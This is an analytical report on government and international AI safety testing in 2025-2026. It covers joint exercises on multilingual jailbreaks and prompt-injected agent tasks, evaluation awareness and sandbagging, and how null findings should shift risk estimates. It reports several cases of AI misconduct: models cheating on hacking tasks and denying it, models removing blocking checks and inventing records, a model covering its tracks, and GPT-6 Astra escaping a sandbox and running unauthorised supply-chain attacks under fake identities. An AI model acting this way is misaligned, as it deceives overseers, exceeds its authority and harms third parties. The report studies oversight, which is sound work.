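### Why governments must settle the settings first

Suppose two governments agree that developers must add safeguards to any model that scores at least 95 percent on a test of knowledge useful for making weapons, and the scores come out as they did on the maths problems. The same model would need safeguards under the American settings, where it scores 96.4 percent, but not under Singapore's original settings, where it scores 89.9 percent. Each government could then accuse the other of breaking the agreement.

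Fixing Singapore's settings would still leave Britain's result unclear. Britain's score of 94.8 percent, which nobody corrected, is just below the threshold, with a margin of error of 0.6 points that extends above it. The governments would have to agree in advance on the software, the length limit, the instructions and how to treat borderline scores. Otherwise, a government that wanted a model on the market could choose settings that gave the model a low score. A government could also lower the score by mistake, because cutting off a model's answers makes it look less capable and, on a test of dangerous knowledge, therefore safer.

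Agreement on methods also affects how much a test result should change a sceptic's mind. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a sound test detects a dangerous capability in 90 percent of the models that have it and wrongly reports it in 10 percent of those that don't. A positive result is then nine times as likely for a model with the capability as for one without it. A government that initially saw a 2 percent chance that a model had the capability would raise its estimate to about 16 percent. If the government thinks there is an even chance that the set-up was faulty, and that a faulty test is no better than a coin toss, the ratio falls from 9 to about 2.3 and the estimate rises only to about 5 percent. The joint exercises could therefore help to narrow differences in belief later, by making other test results harder to dismiss.

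### February 2025: safeguards in ten languages

The second exercise tested whether safeguards that work in English also work in other languages. Singapore ran the main test, and institutes from Japan, Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Kenya, South Korea and the United Kingdom took part. The institutes gave two open-weight models, Mistral Large and Google's Gemma 2, up to 699 prompts in each language (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026, *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages*). Some prompts were requests for help with crimes, privacy violations or copyright infringement. Others were jailbreaks, which are meant to trick a model into ignoring its rules. Speakers of each language judged whether each response was acceptable, and a third AI model did the same so that the institutes could compare its judgments with the human ones.

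Across the languages, people accepted an average of 85.1 percent of one model's responses and 73.7 percent of the other's. Vij and colleagues don't say which model was which. Safeguards were usually slightly weaker outside English, but no language fell more than about 10 to 15 percent behind. On privacy, English did worse than the best of the other languages by about 8 percent for one model and 14 percent for the other.

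The safeguards were weakest against jailbreaks. In Japanese, Korean and Kiswahili, at least one of the two models responded acceptably to only about half of them. The type of jailbreak could matter more than the language. In French, both models scored above 90 percent against attacks that disguise forbidden words, but only 20 percent against attacks that manipulate the format of the answer. A government that tested only the first type would have greatly overestimated the safeguards.

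The AI judge disagreed with the human reviewers on 18.9 percent of responses in Japanese and 15 percent in Telugu. These disagreements are as large as the differences between languages that the exercise was meant to measure, so a test that relied on the judge alone could have missed a real difference or shown one that didn't exist. Most often, the model opened with a warning but then gave harmful help anyway, and the judge treated the warning as sufficient. For example, one prompt asked about running a DNA test on a lock of a named man's hair. The judge approved the response because it was factual and included a warning, while the human reviewer thought it encouraged the test.

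Human reviewers can also reach different verdicts for good reasons. Canada's reviewer assessed the Cantonese responses under Canadian law, which stopped protecting T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land* in 2016. A prompt meant to elicit copyright infringement was therefore harmless in Canada, though it might not be elsewhere. Most languages had few reviewers, and the scores come from a single run. Japan and Australia repeated the tests in Japanese and Mandarin on slightly different computing set-ups, but Vij and colleagues don't report those scores separately.

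Britain led a second set of tests, on hacking. Its institute tested Mistral Large on 40 hacking challenges from the Cybench benchmark, ten times each in English and Korean, and on 13,000 prompts from a French benchmark, also ten times each. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025) reports the number of tests but not the model's scores. It also warns against treating either part of the exercise as evidence that a system is unsafe or fit for release.

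### July 2025: AI agents

The third exercise, with the same nine participants as the second, tested AI agents. In the part on information leaks and fraud, two agents attempted 156 tasks in each of nine languages, using simulated tools such as email and file readers. *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes three kinds of task. Some were openly harmful requests. Others were harmless requests in which a file or web page contained a hidden instruction, such as to send the user's money to a stranger. The rest were vague or carried risks the user hadn't noticed, such as a request to post messages when one of them contained a password.

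Human reviewers passed about 46 percent of one agent's attempts and 23 percent of the other's. Results were slightly better in English overall, but only the first agent showed this advantage. The pass rates are lower than those in the second exercise, and Seah and colleagues suggest that agents may be harder to make safe than chatbots. They also note that the models and tasks had changed, and that the sample was so small that a difference of two percentage points amounts to about three tasks.

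The pass rate is also a poor measure of danger because it combines safety with competence. On a vague or risky request, an agent failed if it leaked a password or if it couldn't use its tools. In English, about 30 percent of attempts at benign tasks broke down during execution. An agent too incompetent to do much harm could therefore get a low score, and a more capable version could score higher while being more dangerous if a criminal used it.

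Signs that agents knew they were being tested, known as evaluation awareness, made the results even harder to interpret. One model was asked to invent an identity and use it to apply for a US Social Security number, and it complied while calling the task an exercise. The reviewers counted at least seven cases in English in which an agent seemed to know it was in a simulation. Such an agent might refuse the same request in real life, and the test would then overstate the danger.

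AI judges did worse with agents than they had with chatbots. Depending on the language, one of the two judges disagreed with human reviewers on 15 to 36 percent of tasks and the other on 23 to 41 percent. They were generally too lenient, though in Mandarin both were stricter than the human reviewers. In one task, an agent was supposed to move money out of stolen accounts, and the judges classed the request as benign.

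In the hacking tests, the British, EU and Australian institutes ran two open-weight models, labelled E and F, on the 40 Cybench challenges and 79 easier ones from the InterCode benchmark, then changed one setting at a time. The choice of benchmark mattered most. With standard instructions, Model E solved about 68 percent of the InterCode challenges and 11 percent of the Cybench ones. Changing the instructions, removing a tool or doubling the amount of text a model could use made little difference. But raising the temperature, which makes a model's output more random, from 0.55 to 1.15 cut Model E's InterCode score by 39 percent and hardly affected Model F. UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise* reports this finding inconsistently, because its summary swaps the two models.

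The rule for counting a challenge as solved can affect results as much as the test settings do. Model F had ten attempts at each of the 79 InterCode challenges, and it solved 45 of them on some attempts but not on others. A government worried about a hacker who can keep trying would count a challenge as solved after one success, while a company deciding whether to rely on the model for routine work would look at its average success rate. The government would therefore rate the model as much more capable than the company would, based on the same transcripts.

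Faults in the test setup caused some of the failures. One challenge gave the wrong name for a file, which caused four of the ten attempts at it to fail. A keyword search found signs of technical faults, such as missing files or broken internet access, in 40 percent of Model F's failed attempts and 13 percent of Model E's. Seah and colleagues say that the models could still have solved these challenges another way, but that the faults may have made the models look less capable than they were.

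### From exercises to written guidance

Since July 2025, the Network has focused on documenting good practice. Members met industry representatives in San Diego that December. On 13 February 2026, the Network published a list of agreed practices and open questions for automated tests, in which software or an AI model marks the answers. NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026) calls the consensus preliminary and notes that much of it reflects CAISI's own work.

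UK AISI reports that three members published papers in July on questions left open in February. Singapore's institute discusses how to test a whole AI product instead of only the model inside it. France's institute advises testers with little money to start by asking which results would change a decision. Canada's institute argues for openness about methods, but would withhold details that could help people build weapons or bypass safeguards. This exception is sensible, but it will make the tests for the most severe harms the hardest for foreign governments to check.

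In July 2026, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science also completed its first best-practice document, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*. Following much of its advice would have caught problems from the exercises. It recommends that testers start with small trial runs, record every setting, read the transcripts, repeat each question and check AI judges against human ones. It also recommends that they adjust their instructions on one set of questions and take the final score from another, because the adjusted instructions may suit only the questions they were tested on.

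The document takes a middle position on the disagreement over SQuAD2.0. Testers should always mark answers by the same rules, but they may give different models different instructions if they want to know the most each can do. Two governments that follow this advice could still get different scores if one works harder to draw out a model's best performance. To avoid this, they would need to agree on the test's purpose and on how much effort to put in.

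The document is advice for outside evaluators, and no government has to follow it. It leaves out safeguards and agents, the main subjects of the second and third exercises, although the Network plans to work on agents next. It doesn't cover how to interpret results either, so two governments could follow every instruction, get the same score and still disagree about how much danger the score implies.

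### Who took part

China is not a member of the Network and took part in none of the exercises. The institutes tested models in Mandarin and Cantonese without it, and the models they named came from American and French companies. Chinese officials therefore gained no first-hand reason to trust the Network's methods, and nobody has learned whether a Chinese institute using the same settings would get the same scores. India is also outside the Network, although the third exercise included Hindi and Telugu.

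American involvement declined from one exercise to the next. Japan AISI's *Evaluation reports for the 2nd and 3rd joint testing exercise* refers to ten participating countries, but both full reports list nine participants and omit the United States, though the third exercise used CAISI's version of Cybench. The United States is still in the Network, and CAISI hosted the December 2025 meeting in San Diego. NIST says that CAISI takes part to promote innovation, reflect American values and "counter authoritarian influence", and this last aim makes it unlikely to welcome a Chinese institute.

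The members that did take part had unequal roles. Adan and colleagues found that the institutes leading each exercise also ran the models and built the analysis tools, and found no record of Kenya or Canada running a model in any of the three exercises. Kenya marked Kiswahili responses in the second exercise and wrote ten fraud tasks for the third, but the leaders ran those tasks. The records don't show whether Kenya and Canada wanted a bigger role. Staff who only mark answers can tell their governments whether the marking was fair, but would find it hard to notice software faults like those that lowered Singapore's maths score.

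### Have governments used the results?

No member government appears to have cited a joint testing exercise when saying how dangerous it thinks AI is, even in official announcements of the exercises. The European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025) says that agents pose new risks because people supervise them less, but it doesn't say how large the risks are or use the results to support the point. The Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains* (2025) says the aim was to improve testing methods, not to rank models. The department's notice about the second exercise, *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025), explains why safety checks need to work in every language but doesn't estimate the risk either. The British government cited UK AISI's own tests of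 frontier models when it wanted to reassure the House of Lords in February 2026.

The exercises gave governments little to cite. A minister can't warn the public about a model identified only as "Model B", and a score on school maths problems doesn't measure the chance of a catastrophe. The institutes could make a future exercise more useful by testing a named model for a dangerous capability and asking each participating government for its risk estimate before and after. Each government would then have to say what it thought the score meant. The Network's guidance has so far not covered how to interpret scores in terms of risk.

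## Does a government test that finds no danger lower anyone's risk estimate?

No government or developer appears to have published a lower risk estimate and cited a null finding (a test result in which no dangerous capability was found) as the reason. Such a finding should lower an estimate at least a little. This effect should be easier to find with pre-deployment tests than with the joint exercises, because pre-deployment tests usually concern a named model and a severe harm.

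### How much a null finding should count

Suppose a test flags a dangerous model with probability s and wrongly flags a safe one with probability f. A dangerous model then passes with probability 1 − s and a safe one with probability 1 − f, so by the definition given earlier:

likelihood ratio of a null finding = (1 − s) ÷ (1 − f)

If a government thinks a new model has a 20 percent chance of being dangerous (odds of 0.25), how far a clean test result lowers that estimate depends on how many dangerous models the test catches. Suppose the test wrongly flags 5 percent of safe models. If it catches 90 percent of dangerous ones, a clean result multiplies the odds by 0.1 ÷ 0.95, or about 0.105, and the estimate falls to about 2.6 percent. If it catches only half of them, the multiplier is about 0.53 and the estimate falls only to about 12 percent.

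The false alarm rate matters much less than s, the chance that the test flags a dangerous model. If the better test wrongly flagged 40 percent of safe models instead of 5 percent, a null finding would still lower the estimate to 4 percent. People who disagree about what a null finding shows are therefore mostly disagreeing about s.

More tests help only if they fail for different reasons. If two independent tests each catch half of dangerous models and both find no danger, the estimate falls from 20 percent to about 6.5 percent. If the same trick gets a model past both, the second test adds nothing, and the estimate stays at the 12 percent or so reached after the first.

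Testers can roughly estimate s by training a model to misbehave in a known way and checking whether the test catches it. Redwood Research, which studies how to control AI systems that may be untrustworthy, notes that auditors in one recent exercise of this kind failed to identify the planted model. Most government tests have no published value of s.

### Why a test can miss a dangerous model

The simplest reason is that a test may end too soon to find the danger. UK AISI's experts look for "universal jailbreaks", which are general ways of getting round a model's safety rules. DSIT's December 2025 announcement, *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, reports that finding one took them minutes with one model and several hours with a later model. A team that had given up on the later model after an hour would have reported no universal jailbreak, although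 one existed.

How long a test runs also affects whether it finds a danger. In late 2026 UK AISI tested whether models could break into Zero Energy, a simulated company network. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in every run it completed, but its median run took 42.6 hours, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). If the testers had stopped each run after a day, they would have recorded at least half of those successes as failures.

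Weak elicitation has a similar effect. In some of its hacking tests, UK AISI limits each model to 2.5 million tokens, the small chunks of text that models read and write, to compare results across models. ITPro's *AI is getting better at security* reports that the institute thinks this cap lowers success rates. GPT-6.2 Astra, a later model, used a median of 73.1 million tokens per run on Zero Energy, about 29 times the cap. UK AISI thought better supporting software, a larger budget or a human guide could have improved the results further. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* notes that the institute therefore presents them as the least the models can do.

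The kind of access testers have also affects what a null finding means. UK AISI turned off the models' cyber safeguards for the Zero Energy test, as its *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) explains. If a model fails a hacking test only because its safeguards are on, the result is reassuring only while they hold.

Test results may not hold for long. In June 2026, days after Anthropic released Fable 5, researchers at Amazon reported a way around its safeguards that let it find software flaws. Anthropic said this report prompted the US government's order against foreign users, according to Associated Press' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Claude models after cybersecurity alarm* (2026). Any earlier test that had found the safeguards sound would have been out of date by then. Developers can also update a model after a test, and customers can connect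 it to new tools.

Asking a model what it did cannot replace a thorough test. UK AISI tested five frontier models for cheating on hacking tasks. All five cheated, and most would not admit it when asked (Constantin, 2026, *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*).

### Models that recognise a test

Evaluation awareness, a model's ability to tell tests from real use, could lower s more than any of these. Joe O'Brien writes in *Evaluation Awareness* that frontier models can already make this distinction with high reliability. He says models may exploit it by scoring badly on purpose in tests of dangerous skills, which researchers call sandbagging, or by acting more cooperatively than they otherwise would.

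The best current figures come from an OpenAI study published on 3 November 2026, in which Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen compared how six models behaved in a safety test of whether they respected warnings and in similar real work by the company's coding tool, Codex. Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) reports that the models mentioned being tested in their written reasoning in 57.0 to 83.7 percent of test runs but in only 4.6 to 23.5 percent of real cases.

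Suppose a dangerous model recognised a test 70 percent of the time, roughly the middle of that first range, and always hid its abilities when it did. A test that would otherwise catch 90 percent of such models would then catch 27 percent, and finding no danger would lower the 20 percent estimate only to about 16 percent. Repeating the test would help if recognition were partly random, because a single run in which the model didn't recognise the test would expose its abilities, but it wouldn't help if the model recognised the test from the same clue every time.

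But the six models respected warnings less often in the test than in real work, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points. Their guesses about what the test was measuring seem to explain much of this gap. When a model guessed correctly that the test was about warnings, it succeeded 61.3 percent of the time, compared with 22.8 percent when it guessed that the test was about resisting malicious instructions hidden in its material. In this case, evaluation awareness made the models look more dangerous than they were. Hsu and Arnesen caution that they could only roughly match test cases to real ones and that six models is a small sample.

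This is mildly good news about current models, but it doesn't restore confidence in null findings. The study concerned models trying to do what they thought the examiner wanted, and a model with something to hide would have a different aim. The figures also count only cases in which a model wrote that it was being tested. Anthropic concedes in its 2026 Risk Report that models may recognise tests more consistently than researchers believe, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*.

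The problem may be growing. *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (Schoen and Nitishinskaya, 2026) studied models' reasoning about how people grade and supervise them. OpenAI reports that this reasoning had increased during training. It also says each generation of models more easily spots inconsistent tool responses and made-up data, so a newer model may recognize a test as fake even if an older one did not.

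Redwood Research draws the harshest conclusion, arguing that if models often know they are being audited and can conceal their aims when they do, we shouldn't expect an audit to catch even a thoroughly misaligned model. In the formula, s would then be close to zero, and a clean result should barely lower anyone's risk estimate. The argument is weaker for tests of ability than for tests of intentions, because a model has to know how to do a task before it can choose to fail at it, and testers can sometimes draw out a hidden ability, for example by training the model.

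### What the institutes have reported

Governments began testing AI models before deployment under agreements that were not legally binding. In 2024 the UK institute tested Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its release and shared the results with its American counterpart, according to SC Media's *OpenAI, Anthropic to give model access to NIST's AI Safety Institute*. The American agreements of August 2024 were memorandums that either side could abandon, according to Jackson (2024) in *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute*. In late 2024 the two institutes jointly tested an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1. Newer models have long since surpassed both, so those results are now mainly of historical interest.

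UK AISI published its broadest null finding in December 2025, in a report on two years of testing. Computer Weekly's *AI safeguards improving, says UK government-backed body* reports that no model showed harmful or spontaneous behaviour, and that early signs of abilities linked to autonomy appeared only in tightly controlled experiments. AISI also found some weakness in every system's safeguards, and a rise in success on apprentice-level hacking tasks from under 9 percent in 2023 to around 50 percent in 2025.

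British ministers emphasised the report's reassuring findings. Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, said it put "evidence, not speculation" at the heart of the debate, and in its announcement his department described "huge strides" in safeguards. Neither said how likely they thought severe harm was, before or after the report. In February 2026, the government's spokesman in the Lords cited the number of tests UK AISI had run but did not say what they had found.

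By August 2026 the December finding no longer described the most advanced models. Eastern Eye's *UK AI Security Institute Exposes the Most Dangerous Behaviours of Advanced AI* reports that UK AISI had watched Anthropic's Mythos model attempt a cyberattack and cover its tracks without being told to. The earlier finding may have been correct for the models tested, but it would be a mistake to apply it to AI in general.

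UK AISI spent five months building the network for the Zero Energy test and predicted that no model released in 2026 would break into it. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which came out in limited form in June, failed on every attempt, but GPT-6 Astra, released in September, broke in. Someone who took Sol's failure as evidence that hardened networks were safe from AI would have been proved wrong within about ten weeks.

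CAISI's null findings are much harder to trace. It has stopped publishing its research, so outsiders don't know how many of its more than 40 evaluations found no danger. At the end of June, the administration allowed Anthropic to make Fable 5 widely available again but limited Mythos 5 to approved American organisations. Test results or new safeguards may have reassured officials about Fable 5, or officials may have given in to commercial pressure, so a foreign government can't learn much about the risk from the decision alone.

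Developers describe outside tests and their own in system cards, which set out a model's capabilities and safeguards. A test that finds no danger can help justify a release, but the two leading American developers, Anthropic and OpenAI, now say they don't rely on tests alone. Anthropic's recent system cards describe efforts to make tests more realistic, for example by basing them on real internal work, and the company says it will also keep using other arguments for safety. On 3 December 2026 OpenAI wrote that it wants models to behave well "across far more situations than we can ever test", as quoted in *OpenAI обнаружила слепую зону безопасности ИИ*, an article on the Ukrainian news site РБК-Украина.

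OpenAI has reason for this caution because its AI auditors, which it gives a lot of computing power to search for bad behaviour, found models that had used other people's credentials, removed checks that blocked their progress and invented records. The company says fixed sets of test tasks are vulnerable to models that reason about how they will be graded. The auditors can find rare failures, but their results don't show how often such failures happen in ordinary use.

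The testers don't claim to certify safety either. Unlike a regulator, UK AISI does not approve or ban models, and it has warned against reading a single benchmark result as a precise measure of what a model can do. The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* reports that on 29 November 2026 AISI's leaders told the prime minister there was "no reliable evidence" that current safety techniques would be adequate for much more capable systems. After three years of testing, including many null findings, they were evidently still not confident about the next generation.

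### The biology trial

One null finding from outside the testing institutes is unusually informative because it measured what people could do rather than what a model could answer. In a randomized trial published in February 2026, 153 novices attempted laboratory tasks that resemble steps in producing a virus. Some had AI models from mid-2025, and the rest had only the internet. In the AI group, 5.2 percent completed the tasks, compared with 6.6 percent in the internet-only group.

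Someone who doubts that AI helps people make biological weapons can point out that the group with AI did slightly worse. Someone who worries about it can reply, just as accurately, that hardly anyone in either group succeeded, that the models were already old, and that a terrorist group might recruit people with more training.

The numbers show which fears the trial should reduce. The percentages correspond to four successes among 77 people with AI and five among 76 without. Given nine successes in all, the table shows how much more or less likely that split is if AI helps than if it makes no difference, and what should happen to an estimate of 20 percent that AI helps by that much:

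| Supposed effect of AI on a novice's chance of success | Likelihood ratio | Estimate after the trial |
|---|---|---|
| Raises it by half | 0.67 | 14% |
| Doubles it | 0.41 | 9% |
| Multiplies it by ten | 0.002 | 0.05% |

The trial is therefore strong evidence that mid-2025 models did not transform what novices could do in a laboratory, but weak evidence against a modest benefit, which could still matter if many people tried. It also seems to conflict with the British government's statement two months earlier that AI was helping non-experts do lab work that would previously have been out of reach. Both can be true if AI helps with individual steps but seldom gets a novice through all of them.

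### When the testers lost access

In September 2026 UK AISI could not test several of the newest models. Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 on 1 September without giving the institute access, the first time it had left the institute out of pre-release testing, according to ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*. Henry de Zoete, the head of UK AISI, told a parliamentary committee that no organisation outside the United States had access to the model.

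Later that month the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with the British institute until American authorities had tested them. The companies had just released Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency* reports that a British official confirmed the request to Bloomberg. ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* reports that a senior American official justified it by saying that the developers were American and that "this has been our policy with every new frontier model".

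If that was already the policy, it had not always prevented British testing. Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic's new AI models* notes that UK AISI tested GPT-6 Astra before its release. The US government may have tested that model first and then allowed OpenAI to share it.

Britain regained access in October. Narayan announced that UK AISI was testing the latest models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon, according to The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*. He had lobbied for the change and said a recent summit with King Charles III had helped ministers and technology executives bring it about, according to NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*. With access restored, UK AISI published its test of GPT-6.2 Astra on 1 December. But access still depends on voluntary agreements,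 and Narayan said Britain had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

Unlike a null finding, a missing test provides no new evidence, so if nobody outside the United States tests a model, other governments should keep the estimates they had. The lack of published warnings could still reassure people who don't know that testers were shut out. Voluntary access may also distort the overall record. Mythos 5.1 had relaxed safeguards and went only to approved partners, so it was probably among the models that most needed an outside test. If developers or governments tend to withhold models like that, null findings for the rest will make AI as a whole look safer than it is.

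Even full access before release may come too late. According to Inc. Russia, UK AISI's leaders wrote in their November letter that companies increasingly use their most powerful models internally for months before the public sees them, and may never release some. A test just before release can't detect harm that a model has already done inside the company.

### Do null findings reassure the unworried or restrain the fearful?

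In principle, null findings narrow a belief gap better than findings of danger do. In the earlier example, actor A put the probability of some harm at 2 percent and actor B put it at 30 percent, and a moderately strong finding of danger widened the gap between them. A null finding lowers B's estimate more than A's because B's starts higher. The table assumes that the harm happens only if the model is dangerous and that the test wrongly flags 5 percent of safe models.

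| What A and B believe about the test | A's new estimate | B's new estimate | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both think it catches 90% of dangerous models | 0.2% | 4.3% | 4.1 |
| Both think it catches 50% | 1.1% | 18.4% | 17.3 |
| A thinks it catches 90%, B thinks it catches 20% | 0.2% | 26.5% | 26.3 |

The last row is probably the most realistic. People who fear that AI will deceive its overseers also expect it to deceive testers, so they, unlike people who find that fear far-fetched, have a principled reason to give a null finding little weight. In that row, the gap shrinks by less than 2 points from its original 28, while B's odds go from 21 times A's to about 168 times.

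The British record fits the claim that tests that find no danger mostly reassure people who were not very worried. Ministers who wanted AI to produce growth quoted the reassuring parts of the December report. Already worried critics, such as Redwood Research, responded to such results by questioning the tests. But ministers never said how worried they were beforehand, and the reassurance didn't last. By 30 November 2026, Prime Minister Andy Burnham was warning that AI could advance faster than people's ability to control it.

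Null findings can also correct exaggerated fears. After the biology trial, nobody can reasonably claim that a chatbot from mid-2025 made a novice ten times as likely to succeed in the lab. Sol's failure on Zero Energy likewise counts against any claim that the models of early summer could break into every well-defended network. These corrections apply to specific claims about specific models, and they are useful because false warnings make later ones easier to ignore.

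In cyber security, though, testers have more often underestimated AI's progress. In November 2025, UK AISI estimated that the length of hacking tasks AI could complete was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 it had shortened that estimate to 4.7 months, and two new models then exceeded both trends. A test that finds no dangerous hacking ability should therefore be considered valid for only a short time.

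Testers could make their findings of no danger more persuasive by first running each test on models trained to be dangerous and to hide it, and publishing how many the test detected. A and B might still disagree about whether a real model would hide its abilities better than these models did, but they would start from the same measured value of s.

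## Have findings of danger changed what developers and governments do?

Findings of danger changed several important decisions in 2026. AI developers paused training, limited access to new models and shelved a release. The US government cut foreign users off from two models, and Britain's prime minister put control over AI at the top of his plans for the G20. Most of these decisions followed an incident or a developer's own tests. None is documented as a response to a panel report or a joint testing exercise.

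### Twelve decisions and their triggers

The table lists decisions that suggest someone had come to think AI was more dangerous. The triggers are those that the decision-makers or the press gave, and they may not fully explain the decisions.

| Date in 2026 | Decision | Documented trigger | Kind of trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 April | Anthropic withholds Mythos Preview from general release | Its own view that the model is too powerful | Developer's own results |
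| 12 June | The US suspends foreign nationals' access to Mythos 5 and Fable 5 | A way around Fable 5's safeguards that Amazon researchers found, according to Anthropic | Outside test |
| August | UK AISI tightens internet controls in its hacking tests | AI agents' actions against real targets during one of its tests | Incident |
| 18 August | OpenAI announces a two-week pause in some training | The Hugging Face break-in | Incident |
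| 31 August | Anthropic discloses pauses in some training and in outside hacking tests | Probably its models' break-ins at three organisations | Incident |
| 1 September | OpenAI rates GPT-6 Astra "Critical" for cyber security | Its own investigation | Developer's own results |
| 12 September | Anthropic promises to embed outside evaluators, and OpenAI says it will too | Signs that AI is speeding up AI development | Developer's own results |
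| By 25 September | OpenAI pauses most other work with its most capable models | Agents that got around restrictions | Incident |
| 28 September | The press reports that OpenAI has shelved GPT-6.1 Astra | Internal tests in which the model overstepped its limits | Developer's own results |
| 29 September | President Trump and six companies sign a White House accord | None stated | Unclear |
| 30 November | Britain's prime minister calls for global guardrails and sets up a Cabinet committee on AI | A letter from UK AISI and talks with AI executives and other leaders | Mixed |
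| 1 December | Britain's cyber security agency tells organisations to revisit their risk assessments | UK AISI's Zero Energy test | Outside test |

Incidents triggered four of the twelve decisions, developers' own results another four, and outside tests two. A different selection of decisions would change these counts. Developers also choose which reasons to give, so the record may overstate the importance of their own tests. The table also would not show whether a panel report had made an executive more cautious months before a decision.

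### Mythos Preview and the 32-step attack

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April and claimed it was too powerful for general release (Shah, 2026, *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*). A company can gain from describing its product as dangerously capable, so sceptics had reason to discount the claim until someone else tested the model.

UK AISI tested Claude Mythos Preview on "The Last Ones", a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, from exploring the network to taking it over completely. The institute estimates that the attack would take a human expert about 20 hours. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that the model was the first to finish the attack, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts, and that it completed 22 steps on average. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. Mythos Preview also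 solved 73 percent of a separate set of expert-level hacking tasks. No model could complete any tasks at that level before April 2025.

The simulated network was an easy target because it had no active defenders and setting off alarms had no consequences for the model. UK AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks once someone had given it access, but could not say whether it would succeed against well-defended ones. The model also failed to complete a second simulation, Cooling Tower, which involves industrial equipment. It got stuck in the ordinary computer systems it had to get through to reach that equipment.

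In May the institute tested a newer version of the same model, which finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts. That rise alone is weak evidence of improvement, because if the two versions were equally good, the newer one would still do better by at least this much about 18 percent of the time by chance. The newer version's completion of Cooling Tower in 3 of 10 attempts is better evidence. UK AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 also finished The Last Ones, in 3 of 10 attempts. Anthropic's restraint therefore applied to only one of the two developers that had reached this level.

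The published test did not cause Anthropic to withhold the model, because the company had already announced its decision. Anthropic may have seen the results earlier, though, since UK AISI describes the work as pre-deployment testing. The clearest effect was on the institute's own testing. It judged that networks without defences would soon be too easy to show differences between the strongest models, so it built harder ones, including Zero Energy, with advice from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC).

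If Anthropic's account is right, the US order of 12 June followed an outside test, but another company's researchers ran it. The order concerned a specific hole in Fable 5's safeguards, so it is poor evidence that officials had revised their general view of AI. According to Qiaeru's *GPT-6 Astra goes critical and OpenAI keeps the key* (2026), a blog post that cites Axios, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said on 1 September that "we trust Anthropic" because the company had "done what we asked". This is a single second-hand remark, but the reason it gives for trusting Anthropic is the company's cooperation, not what its models can do.

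### OpenAI's Critical rating for Astra

On 1 September OpenAI placed GPT-6 Astra at the Critical level for cyber security, one level above High in its safety framework. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* bases the rating on the company's own investigation. Astra had broken out of a web browser's protective sandbox and run commands on the underlying computer. It had also combined several flaws in a hardened operating system to give an ordinary user account full control.

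The rating led OpenAI to isolate the model more strictly, encrypt its saved versions and monitor sessions in which it uses tools, according to Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026). But OpenAI began releasing Astra to selected customers two days later. A Critical rating describes what a model could do without safeguards, so a company can raise the rating and still think the chance of serious harm is small. OpenAI changed its stated view of Astra's abilities and how it released the model, but it is harder to tell whether its overall risk estimate rose.

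Other testers agreed that Astra was a large advance. The security company Irregular tested it on current software and hardware with no planted flaws. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports substantial gains over an earlier model on easy, medium and hard challenges, although neither model solved any "Elite" challenges.

### UK AISI's test of whether Astra stays within its limits

UK AISI tested whether Astra would attack targets that nobody had told it to attack. The institute ran the test in a simulation before the model's public release and switched off the safeguards that normally block hacking.

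Researchers gave GPT-6 Astra a summary of earlier failed attempts at a hacking task. In some runs, it then tried a supply chain attack on software outside the test. In this kind of attack, an attacker hides malicious code in a program that other people rely on. Punto Informatico's *GPT-6 Astra può eseguire attacchi supply chain* reports that Astra invented several identities, made harmless contributions under some of them to win trust, and posted comments supporting its own code until a reviewer accepted it.

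Astra completed such an attack in 29.2 percent of runs, compared with 6.3 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol and none for GPT-5.5, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). UK AISI then rewrote the instructions to say that only the listed, local systems were in scope, but Astra still occasionally attacked other systems. It often asked for permission first and received an automatic reply telling it to use its best judgement. It sometimes treated this reply as approval, even when it had written in its reasoning that the reply was probably automatic.

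The institute's main caveat is that Astra may have behaved differently because it noticed it was in a simulation. The institute still thinks the model might attempt the same thing outside a simulation.

OpenAI had reached a more favourable conclusion, stating in its *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* that Astra is less likely than Sol to violate security and safety restrictions overall. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* reports that in one simulation of 54,218 tasks, Astra received 34 flags for serious misbehaviour and Sol received 73. In one flagged case, Astra took a password-like credential and used it to read people's Slack messages.

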